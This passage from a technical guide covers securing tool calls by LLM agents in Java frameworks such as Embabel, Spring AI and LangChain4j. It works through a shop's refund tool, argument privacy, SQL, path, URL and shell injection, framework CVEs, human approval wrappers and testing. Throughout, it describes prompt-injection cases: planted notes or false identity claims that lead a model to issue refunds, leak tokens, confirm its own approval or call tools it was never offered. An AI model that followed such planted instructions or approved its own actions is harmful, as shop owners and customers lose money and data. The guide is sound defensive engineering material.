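These values reach every tool in the agent process. An action can also set values for a single model interaction by calling `withToolCallContext` on the prompt runner. Embabel merges the two sets and uses the interaction's value if both contain the same key.

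That rule can undo the authority check. Suppose an earlier action asks a model to turn the customer's message into a `DamageReport` with a `customerId` field, and a later action passes `report.customerId()` to the prompt runner as context. This value replaces the one from the login session. A customer who writes "I am customer 93" could then get refunds on customer 93's orders, even though the refund method hasn't changed. Identity should come only from the process options, and an action should use different key names for its own values.

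The source of the process value matters too. In an example by Johnson and colleagues, the tenant comes from the `X-Tenant-Id` HTTP header. Anyone sending a request can set that header, so the example is safe only if a gateway in front of the application replaces it with a verified value.

If the application sets no context, Embabel supplies an empty one, and the corrected tool refuses to pay. Without this check, a tool might search for orders with a null customer, and some database libraries would return guest purchases, which have no customer attached.

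The model can still see a value hidden from the schema if the tool includes it in a result or an error message.

Spring AI and LangChain4j offer similar mechanisms:

| Framework | Parameter in the tool method | Where the application sets it | If two values conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embabel | `ToolCallContext` | Agent process or one interaction | The interaction's value wins |
| Spring AI 2.0 | `ToolContext` | Client default or one request | The request's value wins |
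| LangChain4j | `InvocationParameters` | Each call to the AI Service | The call has only one set |

Embabel's context is immutable, while LangChain4j keeps its parameters in a map that tools can change. One tool can use the map to pass data to another, but a tool that stores the model's arguments under `userId` would change the identity that later tools rely on. LangChain4j can also give a tool the conversation's ID through `@ToolMemoryId`. If the browser supplies that ID, a customer could send someone else's.

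### What Embabel sends to MCP servers

When Embabel calls a tool on an MCP server, it also sends the tool call context in the request's `_meta` field. By default, it sends every entry in the context.

One of Johnson and colleagues' examples shows how this can leak a token. It copies the request's `Authorization` header into the context as `authToken` so that a customer lookup can use it. If the same agent process later calls a web search tool on an outside MCP server, the search company receives the user's token. Anyone who obtains the token may be able to act as that user until it expires, without tricking a model. In another example, an action puts a person's name and star sign into the context and then offers the model web tools, so the name and star sign go to any MCP server that runs one of those tools.

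The application can prevent this with a list of permitted keys:

```java
@Bean
public ToolCallContextMcpMetaConverter mcpMeta() {
    return ToolCallContextMcpMetaConverter.allowKeys("correlationId");
}
```

Now the carrier's server receives only a correlation ID, which helps both companies match their logs. Embabel also offers `denyKeys`, which sends everything except the named entries, and `noOp`, which sends nothing. With `denyKeys`, a new secret is exposed unless someone adds it to the list. If the shop blocked `authToken` and a colleague later stored a `sessionToken`, Embabel would forward it.

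In the documented examples, the converter receives the context but no information about which server Embabel is calling, so the shop's own MCP server and the carrier's would get the same entries.

Johnson and colleagues advise keeping secrets out of the context and loading them from configuration or a secrets store. That is right for the application's own API keys, but a user's token is a harder case because the shop's order service can use it to check the user's permissions itself. If the tools used a shared service account instead, a mistake in one tool could expose every customer's orders. A team that keeps user tokens in the context for this reason should set the allowlist before it connects the first outside server.

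### Personal data in the arguments

An allowlist for the context doesn't restrict the arguments, which the model writes. If the carrier's `trackParcel` tool has an optional `notes` field, the model may fill it with the customer's phone number and a description of the cracked lid. These details are correct and no attacker is involved, but the carrier doesn't need them to find a parcel.

Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, cite a survey of 2,344 interface specifications for OpenAI's custom GPTs, in which 36.9% had at least one loosely defined text field such as `notes` or `query`. Their system, ArguShield, intercepts each call before it leaves the application and makes one of three decisions about every value in it:

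- Keep: send the value.
- Ask: hold the value back until the user agrees.
- Hide: remove the value.

ArguShield's decision to keep a value, ask about it, or hide it depends on where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this recipient should have it. Fixed rules turn these three findings into a decision, so the same findings always give the same result. Checks on the origin of arguments would accept a phone number from the shop's own customer record, but ArguShield can still hold it back. For `trackParcel`, the clear choices would be to keep a parcel number the customer typed, ask about a phone number from the customer's profile, and hide old complaints.

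Fu and Fu tested four models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Half were standard, and half were high-risk, with stricter limits on who may receive what. The table gives averages across the models. A leak is a value the system sent without asking when it should have asked or removed the value.

| Protection | Leaks, standard tasks | Leaks, high-risk tasks | Tasks completed, standard | Tasks completed, high-risk |
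| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction in the prompt | 4% | 4% | 75% | 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The instruction in the prompt prevented slightly more leaks than ArguShield, but the models also left out details that the tools needed. An instruction is still the easiest option for a team that wants to try something now, though its effect on task completion varies by model. With the instruction, Qwen3.7-Plus completed 87% of standard tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 55%.

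ArguShield's 97% task completion rate assumes that users approve every value it asks about. If they refused every time, agents would still complete about 93% of tasks, so most of the questions concerned details the tasks didn't need. It asked about roughly a fifth of all values, often enough that real users might start approving without reading. Most of the remaining leaks were minor. On standard tasks, it let through 55.2% of the low-consequence values it should have held back, such as preferences, but only 2.0% of medical, financial and similar data.

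Fu and Fu wrote the tasks and decided which values counted as leaks, so their tests on material others wrote are more informative. Agents given tool definitions from 26 public MCP servers, including Shopify's and GitHub's, leaked something in 24 scenarios without protection and in one with it. On 123 tasks from AgentDAM, an independent privacy benchmark, protection reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 79.7% to 20.3% and the share of tasks completed from 96.7% to 93.5%.

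The shop can get part of this benefit by narrowing the schema. If it writes its own method that accepts only a parcel number and calls the carrier's service, the model has no `notes` field to fill.

### SQL, file paths, URLs and shell commands

Some arguments are small programs or addresses that other software interprets. Checking that such an argument is a string gives little protection, because a string can contain a command to delete a table. The general rule is that the developer writes the structure and the model supplies only the values within it.

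For SQL, this means a fixed query with placeholders. Placeholders work for values but not for column names, so the model should choose the column from an enum:

```java
String column = switch (sort) {
    case DATE -> "ordered_at";
    case PRICE -> "price";
};
return jdbc.query(
    "select id, price from orders where customer_id = ? and city = ? order by " + column,
    orderMapper, customerId, city);
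```

`customerId` comes from the context, and `city` and `sort` come from the model. Developers easily forget field names when they protect a query. In LangChain4j, for example, the MariaDB and pgvector stores, which search for texts with similar meanings, inserted the names of filter fields into SQL without adequate escaping. According to Debian's entry for this vulnerability, *CVE-2026-55405*, a crafted name could extract data, stall the database or delete rows. MITRE's entry rates it 7.6 (high).

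If a reporting tool has to accept whole queries, it should run them through a read-only account that can access only the rows the user may read, with limits on time and result size. Searching the query for words like `DELETE` is not enough, because a `SELECT` can call a database function that changes data.

File paths need a check after Java has combined the folder and the name:

```java
Path base = Path.of("/srv/shop/invoices").toRealPath();
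Path file = base.resolve(name).normalize();
if (!file.startsWith(base)) {
    return "No file read: the name must be an invoice in this folder.";
}
```

Without the check, the name `../customers.csv` leads out of the folder, and an absolute path such as `/etc/passwd` replaces the folder. If the folder may contain symbolic links, the method also has to call `toRealPath` on the file and repeat the check. Spring AI did not properly check file names that a model could influence, so an attacker could write files outside the intended folder (Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in Spring AI* (2026), which rates the severity as low). daily.dev places the flaw in Spring AI's support for Anthropic's Skills API. An application that generates its own file names avoids the problem.

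A URL tool makes requests from inside the company's network, so it may reach an administration page or a cloud provider's credential service that outsiders can't. Exploiting this access is called server-side request forgery. The tool should accept only `https` addresses whose complete host name is on a list of permitted hosts. A test for names that end in `carrier.example` would also accept `evilcarrier.example`. A permitted site can redirect to an internal address, so the tool must refuse redirects or check each new address. A firewall rule gives further protection, because a host name can point to a different machine after the check.

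The example tool `getWebPageContent` in LangChain4j's guide does none of this and fetches whatever address the model supplies. It illustrates annotations, and a developer shouldn't copy it into production unchanged. Spring AI's `BedrockProxyChatModel` also had a request forgery flaw, and AhnLab's *Spring Product Security Update Advisory* lists versions before 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 as affected.

For shell commands, the safest tool doesn't start a shell. Java's `ProcessBuilder` takes a program and a list of arguments, so a semicolon in an argument stays a semicolon:

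```java
List<String> command = switch (goal) {
    case COMPILE -> List.of("mvn", "compile");
    case TEST -> List.of("mvn", "test");
};
new ProcessBuilder(command).directory(project).start();
```

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-461* (2026), an advisory for the Python agent framework PraisonAI, also recommends argument lists and a list of permitted commands, along with explicit consent to shell access and a log of every command. It suggests rejecting dangerous characters too, but that is a weak defence by itself because the developer has to think of them all. Even with the code above, a model that can edit the project can make `mvn test` do anything the build account is allowed to do, because the command runs the project's own code.

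### Flaws in the frameworks themselves

Spring's *DefaultToolCallingManager Global Resolver Fallback Allows Unadvertised Tool Dispatch via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the most relevant published flaw, which under certain conditions let Spring AI run a tool that the application had not offered to the model in the request. If a shop had left `issueRefund` out of the tools for parcel enquiries, a planted instruction might still have triggered it.

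The cause, as the title suggests, was a lookup in Spring AI's application-wide register of tools. When a request didn't include the tool that the model named, the program could look for it there. The current guide describes this lookup as off by default and warns that switching it on makes every registered tool callable. Tool objects that the developer creates for a single request are not in the register.

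The flaw affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.9, 1.1.0 to 1.1.8, and 2.0.0. Version 2.0.1 fixes it for everyone, but the fixed 1.x versions are available only to customers with enterprise support. Teams on the free 1.x releases therefore have to move to 2.0.1 and deal with the changes to the tool loop.

If a local tool and an MCP tool have the same name, `ChatClient` rejects the request, but a hand-written loop that calls `ChatModel` directly silently runs whichever comes first in the list. An outside server could therefore replace the shop's own `lookUpOrder`. The developer can prevent this by calling `validateToolCallbacks` on the combined list.

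Other advisories concern components around the tools. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051173* (2026) describes an injection flaw in how Spring AI deleted entries from the Milvus database; the flaw could disclose or delete data. AhnLab's *Spring Product Security Update Advisory* for versions before 1.0.7 and 1.1.6 lists a data leak and a prompt injection flaw.

A search finds no CVEs in Embabel itself, which may only mean that fewer people have examined it. Embabel uses parts of Spring AI, so a team using Embabel should check which Spring AI version its build includes. The advisory on unoffered tools doesn't establish whether Embabel's own tool loop was affected.

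The corrected refund method would have limited the damage from that flaw. It runs its checks no matter how it is called. It does not pay a refund during a parcel enquiry, because the context contains no claim number.

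## Asking a person to approve a call

The corrected refund method still pays when the model misunderstands a customer. Suppose customer 81 reports the cracked lid from order 4417 and asks what a refund would involve, because they might prefer a new lid. The model calls the refund method for 24.90 euros, and the call passes every check in the code. A person who reviewed the call before it ran could see that the customer had only asked a question.

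Who should approve a call depends on the mistake to be prevented. Asking the customer to confirm that they want the money would prevent this refund. But a customer who makes a false claim would also approve the payment, so protecting the shop against false claims requires approval from a member of staff. The permission checks in the code have to stay in either case, since reviewers won't look up the owner of every order.

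### Pausing a call in Embabel

In Kotlin, `withConfirmation` wraps a tool in a `ConfirmingTool`, which asks for confirmation before every call:

```kotlin
val refundWithApproval = refundThisOrder.withConfirmation { json ->
    val request = mapper.readValue(json, RefundRequest::class.java)
    approvalText(order, request.amount)
}
```

The function in braces receives the model's arguments as a JSON string and returns the text for the reviewer. `approvalText` is the shop's own code. According to Embabel's *ConfirmingTool*, the API page for version 0.5.0, a call then goes through these steps:

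1. The model calls the tool. The wrapper throws an `AwaitableResponseException` containing a `ConfirmationRequest`, and the refund method doesn't run.
2. Embabel pauses the agent process, and the application's user interface presents the request.
3. If the person accepts, Embabel invokes the tool again. The blackboard now holds the confirmation, so the wrapper lets the refund run.

Code that catches every exception would stop this one inside the tool loop, just as it would stop the exception that requests a new plan, and nobody would receive the request for approval.

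A process that needs an answer from a person is in the state `WAITING`. Johnson and colleagues reserve another Embabel state, `PAUSED`, for processes that a scheduling policy has stopped. A staff page that lists only `PAUSED` processes would therefore miss the refunds that need a decision.

The page for `ConfirmingTool` doesn't specify what happens after a refusal, or whether the second call must have the same arguments as the first. If any confirmation on the blackboard were enough, a person could approve 24.90 euros and the model could then request 249. A team that uses this wrapper should test a refusal and a change of arguments with a fake payment service.

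Two related wrappers ask in other ways. `ConditionalAwaitingTool` pauses only some calls. The developer supplies a function that inspects each call and returns either a request to wait for or null, and null lets the tool run at once, as Embabel's *ConditionalAwaitingTool* explains. In outline:

```kotlin
val refundTool = ConditionalAwaitingTool(refundThisOrder) { call ->
    if (isSmallRefund(call)) null else approvalRequest(call)
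}
```

`isSmallRefund` should return false if it can't read the amount, because otherwise a malformed call would skip the approval. It should also add up earlier refunds, because if it checked each amount separately, the model could get around a 50-euro limit by issuing several refunds of 49 euros.

The other wrapper is `TypeRequestingTool`, which a developer adds with `requireType`. It requires a value of a given type before the tool runs, so the application can ask a person for that value. The shop could require a `RefundAmount` that the employee types in. Typing an amount takes longer than clicking "yes", but it makes the employee at least choose one. The tool has to use the employee's figure and ignore any amount from the model. The shop should also test whether a value entered for one order remains on the blackboard and satisfies the requirement for the next.

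### Whether the approved refund is the one that runs

The manual for 1.5.5-SNAPSHOT describes another wrapper, `ConfirmationGuardedTool`, and gives more detail about arguments and refusals. This wrapper stores the arguments of the first call as a proposal. Its two modes differ in who records the answer.

In the default mode, `ASK_VIA_LLM`, the process doesn't pause. The guard returns a message that instructs the model to ask the user and then call a second tool, named `confirm_` followed by the guarded tool's name. If the model passes `accepted=true`, the guard runs the original tool with the stored arguments. If it passes `accepted=false`, the guard cancels the call.

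The documented steps don't check whether the model asked anyone. A model can request a refund and confirm it in the next round of the same tool loop, while the customer is still waiting for a reply. A malicious note in an order could instruct it to do this. In an action that produces a `SupportReply` from a single message, the model may have no way to ask. This mode only reminds the model to ask, so a developer shouldn't count it as approval for a tool that moves money.

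Johnson and colleagues write that "Arguments the user did not see are never executed", but in the default mode this also depends on the model asking again when the arguments change. Suppose the model asks an employee to approve a refund of 24.90 euros, and the employee agrees. Before recording the answer, the model calls the tool again with 249 euros. The new call replaces the open proposal, and the guard returns an instruction to ask again. If the model confirms without asking, the refund is executed with 249 euros, an amount the employee never saw.

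The other mode takes the answer from the application's user interface:

```java
ConfirmationGuardedTool guard = ConfirmationGuardedTool.of(
    refundThisOrder,
    "Refund order " + order.number() + "?",
    ConfirmationMode.PAUSE_PROCESS,
    ConfirmationGuardOptions.DEFAULT);
```

The guard throws an `AwaitableResponseException`, and the process enters the `WAITING` state. The interface passes the person's answer to the request's `onResponse` method. When the process resumes, the next identical call runs the refund. A call with a different amount becomes a new proposal.

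Two calls can count as identical even if their arguments are formatted differently. The guard sorts the JSON keys, removes spaces and explicit nulls, and treats 1 and 1.0 as equal. But it treats differently worded sentences as different, even if they mean the same thing. `refundThisOrder` has a `reason` field, and the model might write "Cracked lid" before the pause and "Lid arrived cracked" after it. The employee would then have to approve the same refund twice. Removing free-text fields from guarded tools avoids this.

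Each approval works only once, so a repeated refund needs a new one. The refund code still needs its idempotency key, because the employee may well approve the second request too.

Developers should test four other things before they use the pausing mode for payments:

- Refusal. The manual describes a cancelled call for the default mode, but for the pausing mode it describes only what follows when the interface resolves the request. An identical call after a "no" must not pay.
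- The confirmation tool. The manual's example passes both tools to the prompt runner. In the pausing mode, the model shouldn't receive one that lets it record the answer itself.
- Earlier side effects. If the action starts again after the pause, a tool that sent an email before the refund request may send it a second time.
- Restarts. A refund might wait overnight, and a new release of the application could lose the process.

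After a person refuses a refund, the model may also keep proposing it until someone approves. The shop can prevent this by saving the refusal with the claim and having `reserve` reject any later refund for that claim.

### What the reviewer needs to read

A model might summarise its request as "Resolve the customer's complaint about order 4417". This would be true of a refund of 24.90 euros, a refund of 249 euros or a cancelled order. The reviewer needs to know what the application will do if they agree, so the application should write the message from the parsed arguments and its own records:

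> Refund 24.90 euros for order 4417 (teapot, delivered) to the customer's original card.
> The customer paid 24.90 euros. Refunded so far: 0.00 euros.
> The shop cannot take this payment back.

The first line gives the action, the amount and the target. The second lets the reviewer notice a wrong amount without opening another page, and the third shows that a mistake would be permanent. A link to the customer's message would help with the case at the start, where the amount was right but the customer hadn't asked for the money.

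Some examples in framework documentation contain less than this. Johnson and colleagues use the fixed text "Create this task?" for their guard, which would be the same for every task. The reimbursement example from Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is better because its code inserts the amount from the tool's arguments into the text and also sends it as data. Above $1000, the text also includes a notice that a manager has to approve. For smaller sums, the text contains only the question of whether to reimburse the amount, without the recipient's name, so a reviewer with two open requests for $200 couldn't tell them apart from the text alone.

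Including the model's stated reason is risky. It may repeat a customer's false claim that the finance department has already agreed, and a reviewer may believe the claim because it appears in the shop's own interface. If staff need the reason, the page should label it as text from the conversation and put it below the amount.

The application should run its ordinary checks before it asks a person to approve a call. `ConfirmingTool` asks for approval before the refund method starts, so a reviewer could spend time approving a 249 euro refund for a 24.90 euro order, only for the method to reject it. The checks have to run again after the approval, because a colleague may have refunded part of the order in the meantime.

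The page that receives the answer needs its own permission check. If the page accepts any request containing the right process ID, a customer who obtains the ID can approve their own refund.

### Adding approval in Spring AI and LangChain4j

In Spring AI 2.0, a developer can put the approval into a hand-written tool loop, between the model's response and the code that runs the tools:

```java
if (response.hasToolCalls() && approvals.needed(response)) {
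    approvals.save(prompt, response);
    return "A member of staff will look at your refund.";
}
```

The web request ends here, so no thread has to wait for the employee. After approval, the application loads the saved response and passes it to `executeToolCalls`. It doesn't call the model again, so the arguments can't change.

`executeToolCalls` runs every call in the response, so if the model requested a refund and an email together, the approval message must list both. The tool context must still identify customer 81 when the refund runs. If the application rebuilds the context from the employee's login session, the refund method will search the wrong person's orders. After a refusal, the application should add a tool result such as "A member of staff declined. No refund made.", because many providers reject a conversation in which a tool call has no result.

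The same approach works with LangChain4j's `ChatModel`. With its AI Services, which run tools automatically, the simplest solution is a tool that only files a request. It works in all three frameworks, and the Embabel version looks like this:

```java
@LlmTool(description = "Ask staff to approve a refund for the open claim.")
public String requestRefund(
        @LlmTool.Param(description = "Amount in euros") BigDecimal amount,
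        ToolCallContext context) {
    String claimId = context.get("claimId");
    approvals.open(claimId, amount);
    return "No refund made yet. A member of staff will decide.";
}
```

`approvals.open` checks the claim and the amount, then saves the request in a database so that it survives an application restart. An employee reviews the request on a web page, and if they approve it, ordinary code pays the refund using the saved values. The model has no tool that pays refunds. *Step 05* of a workshop for the Java framework Quarkus divides the work similarly, with one agent writing a proposal and a person reviewing it. The disadvantage is that the conversation may be over by the time the employee decides, so the application has to notify the customer.

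| Method | What runs after approval | After a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embabel's `ConfirmingTool`, 0.5.0 | A second call to the tool, possibly with other arguments | Needs a test |
| Embabel's guard, default mode | The stored arguments, once the model reports a yes | The guard cancels the call |
| Embabel's guard, pausing mode | The next identical call | Needs a test |
| Hand-written loop in Spring AI or LangChain4j | The saved calls | The application adds a result for the model |
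| Tool that files a request | The saved request, without the model | The application records the refusal |

For refunds, the last method is the easiest to check, because everything after the request is normal business code. The pausing wrappers suit tasks the model can't continue without the result.

### When asking is worth the cost

Every approval takes someone's time, including for the refunds that were right. A simple rule is to ask when

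p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the call is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer notices a wrong call, L is the loss from a wrong call, and c is the loss from asking the reviewer.

Suppose one refund in 200 is wrong (p = 0.005), the reviewer catches 80% of wrong refunds (q = 0.8), and a wrong refund costs the shop $200. Asking costs $0.30, for 36 seconds of work at $30 an hour. The expected saving is 0.005 × 0.8 × $200 = $0.80 per request, or $0.50 after subtracting the cost of asking.

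If the reviewer catches only 20% of wrong refunds, the saving falls to $0.20 and the shop loses $0.10 per request. Reviews break even at q = 0.3. Over 1,000 refunds, five of them wrong, the attentive reviewer prevents four and the shop gains $500 after paying for the reviews, while the inattentive reviewer prevents one and leaves the shop $100 worse off than with no reviews.

By the same rule, with q back at 0.8, asking is worthwhile only if the loss is above $0.30 / (0.005 × 0.8) = $75. The shop could let the assistant refund a $25 teapot without approval but have it ask about a $200 coffee machine.

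The rule leaves out the cost of refusing correct refunds. If employees wrongly refuse 1% of them and each refusal costs $10 in complaints and extra work, this adds about $0.10 to the cost of asking. The rule also uses averages, which can mislead when someone is attacking the shop. If one refund in 200 is wrong on average, the rate could be very different for refunds that follow a malicious note. A loss large enough to close the business calls for a hard limit even if its expected value is small.

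### Habitual approval

q may fall as the number of requests rises. If one refund request in 200 is wrong, an employee approves 199 correct ones for each one they should refuse. Approving requests without reading them is therefore faster and almost always correct.

The shop can learn little about this from approval rates. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of these refunds. One who catches 80% of the wrong ones would approve 99.6%, and one who catches 20% would approve 99.9%. A manager who sees a rate near 100% can't tell whether the reviewer is careless or the assistant is good. To estimate q, the shop has to include some refunds it knows to be wrong, with the payment step disabled, and count how many the reviewers refuse.

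The 80% in the illustration is an assumption. Shavit's audit and ArguShield both produced approval requests often enough for habit to matter, but neither measured how carefully an employee would read the fiftieth request of the day.

The obvious response is to ask less often. Glean's *human in the loop experience for tools*, a guide to the company's workplace agents, describes asking for confirmation when a tool writes data, such as by updating a record or sending an email, but not when it only searches or looks things up. Developers can also exempt individual steps. The confirmations appear only in interactive sessions of Glean's web app, not in Slack or Microsoft Teams, so a team that tests an agent in the browser can't assume that people using it from Slack will be asked to confirm.

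Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses a handler that first checks whether a call is on an allowed list, then whether it is trusted, and sends only the remaining calls to a person. Each entry on such a list should be as narrow as possible. For example, it is reasonable to exempt refunds up to 20 euros on the customer's own order, but listing only the tool name `issueRefund` would exempt refunds of any amount.

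Asking about well-chosen calls can save more than asking about all of them. Suppose the shop asks about only the 100 of its 1,000 refunds where the amount is unusual or the customer's message doesn't contain a request for money, and these include four of the five wrong refunds. A reviewer who catches 80% prevents 3.2 wrong refunds on average, worth $640, and the reviews cost $30. The gain is $610, compared with $500 for reviewing everything, even if having fewer requests doesn't make the reviewer more attentive. If the selection rule missed most of the wrong refunds, the gain would be smaller than from reviewing every refund.

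Other measures reduce the loss when nobody notices in time. The shop could hold each refund for two hours and immediately email the customer the amount and a link to cancel. Customer 81 could then choose the new lid after all. A dishonest customer wouldn't cancel, so staff would also need a list of pending refunds.

A spending limit works even if reviewers approve everything. If the code allows at most $500 of unreviewed refunds a day, a faulty prompt or a successful attack can't cost more than that a day through this tool, however many calls the model makes. The limit has to cover the whole shop, because with a limit per conversation, the total possible loss would grow with the number of conversations.

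The shop can also replace a permanent action with one it can undo. It might issue store credit first and cancel it if a later check finds a mistake. If this reduced the average loss on a wrong $200 refund to $50, the expected saving from an approval would be $0.20, and asking would no longer be worth its $0.30 cost. Customers who want their money back may object to credit, and consumer law may entitle them to a refund, so the shop can't use credit for every claim.

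## Testing and recording tool calls

A developer reorganising the shop's support agent could accidentally add the refund tool to the action that answers parcel questions. The program would still compile and the refund method would still pass its own tests, so the developer might not notice the mistake until the agent issued a refund that no customer had asked for.

The shop needs three kinds of test. Unit tests of the tool method show what the code does with a bad call. Tests with a fake prompt runner show which tools and prompt an action sends. Repeated runs with a real model show which tools the model chooses and how often it chooses wrongly.

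### Bad arguments

The first kind of test calls the corrected refund method directly, with arguments that a confused or manipulated model might write:

```java
@ParameterizedTest
@CsvSource({
    "4417, -24.90", "4417, 0", "4417, 249.00", "4417, 24.901",
    "4471, 24.90",        // belongs to another customer
    "../4417, 24.90"
})
void badRefundPaysNothing(String orderId, BigDecimal amount) {
    var context = ToolCallContext.of(Map.of("customerId", "81", "claimId", "C-12"));

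    String result = tools.refund(orderId, amount, context);

    assertTrue(result.startsWith("No refund made"));
    verifyNoInteractions(payments);
}
```

`payments` is a mock, an object that replaces the payment service and records the calls it receives. The last line matters most because a method could make the payment and still return the right message. The shop also needs a test in which a valid refund goes through, since a method that refused every refund would pass the test above.

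Some protections, such as the row lock and the unique claim number, depend on the database, and a mock doesn't reproduce them. Testcontainers, a library that starts a real database for the duration of a test, lets the shop send two refunds for the same claim at once and check that only one goes through.

### Checking an action without a model

Embabel's *Testing*, a guide without a version number, describes two classes for the second kind of test. `FakeOperationContext` replaces the context that an action normally receives. Its prompt runner, `FakePromptRunner`, records each request and returns an answer that the test prepared with `expectResponse`. This test fails if someone adds a refund tool to the parcel action:

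```java
@Test
void parcelQuestionsGetOnlyTheLookupTool() {
    var context = FakeOperationContext.create();
    context.expectResponse(new ParcelReply("It should arrive on Friday."));

    agent.answerParcelQuestion(new ParcelQuestion("Where is order 4417?"), context);

    assertEquals(1, context.getLlmInvocations().size());
    var interaction = context.getLlmInvocations().getFirst().getInteraction();
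    var names = interaction.getTools().stream()
        .map(tool -> tool.getDefinition().getName())
        .toList();
    assertEquals(List.of("lookUpOrder"), names);
    assertTrue(interaction.getToolGroups().isEmpty());
}
```

The test compares the complete list of tools, so it also fails if someone adds `cancelOrder`. A test that only looked for the name `issueRefund` would miss a tool named `refundThisOrder`. Developers should add the refund tool once to confirm that the test fails.

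The list doesn't show the tools inside a tool group or an unfolding tool, or methods that tool chaining adds later, so the shop has to check those separately.

The same kind of test can inspect the prompt. According to Embabel's *LlmInvocation*, a recorded call in version 0.3.3 has a `prompt` property with the text of all its messages. The shop can check that this text never contains the customer's card reference.

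Embabel also has a base class, `EmbabelMockitoIntegrationTest`, that runs a complete agent in Spring but still replaces the model. Its `verifyNoMoreInteractions` method fails the test if the agent makes a model call that the developer didn't expect.

### Repeated runs with a real model

`FakePromptRunner` would return the prepared `ParcelReply` even if the description of `lookUpOrder` were nonsense. To find out what a model does, the shop has to run one with the production prompts and tools. The test should simulate the payment provider, the email service and the carrier, and reset the order database before each run. Code then compares the payments and the database with the expected result, because the model's reply may be wrong about what happened.

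Johnson and colleagues describe how to create a model service with a dedicated test key outside a full Spring application. A separate key lets the shop limit spending on tests.

A single run provides very little evidence of how reliably a model picks tools. One of Embabel's own tests with real providers asks GPT-4.1 mini for the hottest month in Florida, then checks that an object comes back and that a guardrail ran. This is a sensible test of the connection to OpenAI, but it doesn't measure the reliability of tool choice.

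If a model makes a wrong call in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a wrong call is (1 − p)^n. With p = 14%, 20 runs will all be clean about 5% of the time, so 20 clean runs can't completely rule out an error rate that high. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out 0.5% takes about 600.

Those runs should cover many messages. Six hundred runs of one message measure the error rate for that message only, and models tend to fail repeatedly on particular tasks. The shop would learn more about its customers from sixty messages with ten runs each. The formula would then be only a rough guide, because runs of the same message resemble each other.

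### A test plan for the shop

| Test | Kind | Fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative amount, excessive amount, another customer's order | Unit | The payment service receives a request |
| Two refunds for one claim, at the same time and after a timeout | Unit, with a real database | The customer gets the money twice |
| Parcel question | Fake prompt runner | The action offers anything except `lookUpOrder` |
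| Damage report | Fake prompt runner | The tools differ from the approved list, or the prompt contains a card reference |
| Saved copy of all tool definitions | Comparison, no model | A name, description or input schema has changed |
| "Would I get my money back if the lid arrived cracked?" | Real model | The model calls the refund tool |
| Cracked lid, order 4417 | Real model | The result is anything except one refund of 24.90 euros |
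| Complaint without an order number | Real model | The model makes up a number |
| Courier's note that asks for a refund | Real model | The model calls the refund tool |

The first five tests are cheap and give the same result each time, so they can run whenever someone changes the code. The other four cost money and their results vary between runs. The shop should set an error limit for each of these four in advance, such as two wrong calls in 600 runs, and investigate every wrong call. A call that the refund method blocked still counts as the model's error. If a payment that breaks the shop's rules gets past the method, the code has a bug, which is unacceptable even if the number of errors is within the limit.

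### After a model upgrade or an edited description

The first two kinds of test still pass after a model upgrade, because neither uses a model. The Java code hasn't changed, but the model that chooses the tool and writes its arguments has. Editing a tool's description has a similar effect, because the same model then chooses based on different text. In both cases, the earlier error rates were measured on a system the shop no longer runs.

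An upgrade can also stop tool calls from working. According to Johnson and colleagues' manual, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models don't accept tools through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface when reasoning is switched on, and need the newer Responses interface instead. Teams can't always postpone an upgrade, because providers shut down older models. The same manual lists 1 December 2026 as Google's shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

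Comparing the current tool definitions with a saved copy can trigger a rerun of the model tests. If someone edits a description, the comparison fails, and the developer reruns the tests before saving the new copy. For tools from an MCP server, the application should make the same comparison each time it connects. The developer should also rerun the tests after a change to the prompt, the reasoning effort or the framework version.

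Small differences between two sets of runs are weak evidence of a real change. Suppose the old model makes two wrong calls in 400 runs and the new one makes five. If both had the same true error rate, the seven errors would still split five to two or more unevenly about 45% of the time. The shop would need more runs before blaming the new model, but it could learn something right away by reading the five failures.

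### What to record for each call

Tests can't cover every message, so the shop also needs a record of what happened in production. If customer 81 complains about a missing refund, an employee should be able to find an entry like this one:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T10:42:07Z",
  "runId": "abc-123",
  "user": "customer-81",
  "tool": "refund",
  "arguments": { "orderId": "4471", "amount": 24.90 },
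  "decision": "refused: not this customer's order",
  "approvedBy": null,
  "result": "no payment",
  "model": "example-model-2026-09",
  "definitionsVersion": "37"
}
```

The user's identity in the record has to come from the login session, as it does for the permission check. The decision and the result need separate fields because the shop may allow a refund that the payment provider then declines. `definitionsVersion` identifies the prompt and tool descriptions that the model received.

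The model field should contain the exact version. Many providers accept a name that always points to their latest model, so the same name can refer to different models in different months. In an example from Embabel's manual, the application requests `jev-latest` and the response identifies the model as `jev-2026-09`. The shop should store the name from the response when the provider returns one.

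The refund method is the best place to write this record, because only its code has the reason for the decision. The corrected method returns "No refund made" as ordinary text, so a framework may log the refused call as a success, meaning only that the method finished without an error.

### What to leave out

A log that contains every argument and result can become a second, less protected customer database. In its refund log, the shop needs the order number, the amount and an internal customer number, but not login tokens, card references, addresses or the text of the conversation. The code should list the fields to keep for each tool, as it does for the context sent to MCP servers. Free-text arguments such as `reason` need particular care.

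Replacing a value with its hash, a fixed-length code computed from the value, may not hide it. The shop's order numbers have four digits, so anyone with the log could hash all 10,000 possible numbers and find the one that matches.

Embabel's observability module records much more than this by default. It produces traces, which are timed records of each step in a run, and in 1.5.5-SNAPSHOT these include messages, tool arguments and results. Teams often send traces to an outside service such as Langfuse or LangSmith. One setting removes the content and keeps information such as the model's name and the number of tokens:

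```yaml
embabel:
  agent:
    platform:
      observability:
        capture-message-content: false
```

Older versions used the prefix `embabel.observability`. The current version ignores settings under that prefix without reporting an error, so a team that upgrades should inspect a real trace to confirm that its privacy settings still work.

### Hooks in Embabel and Spring AI

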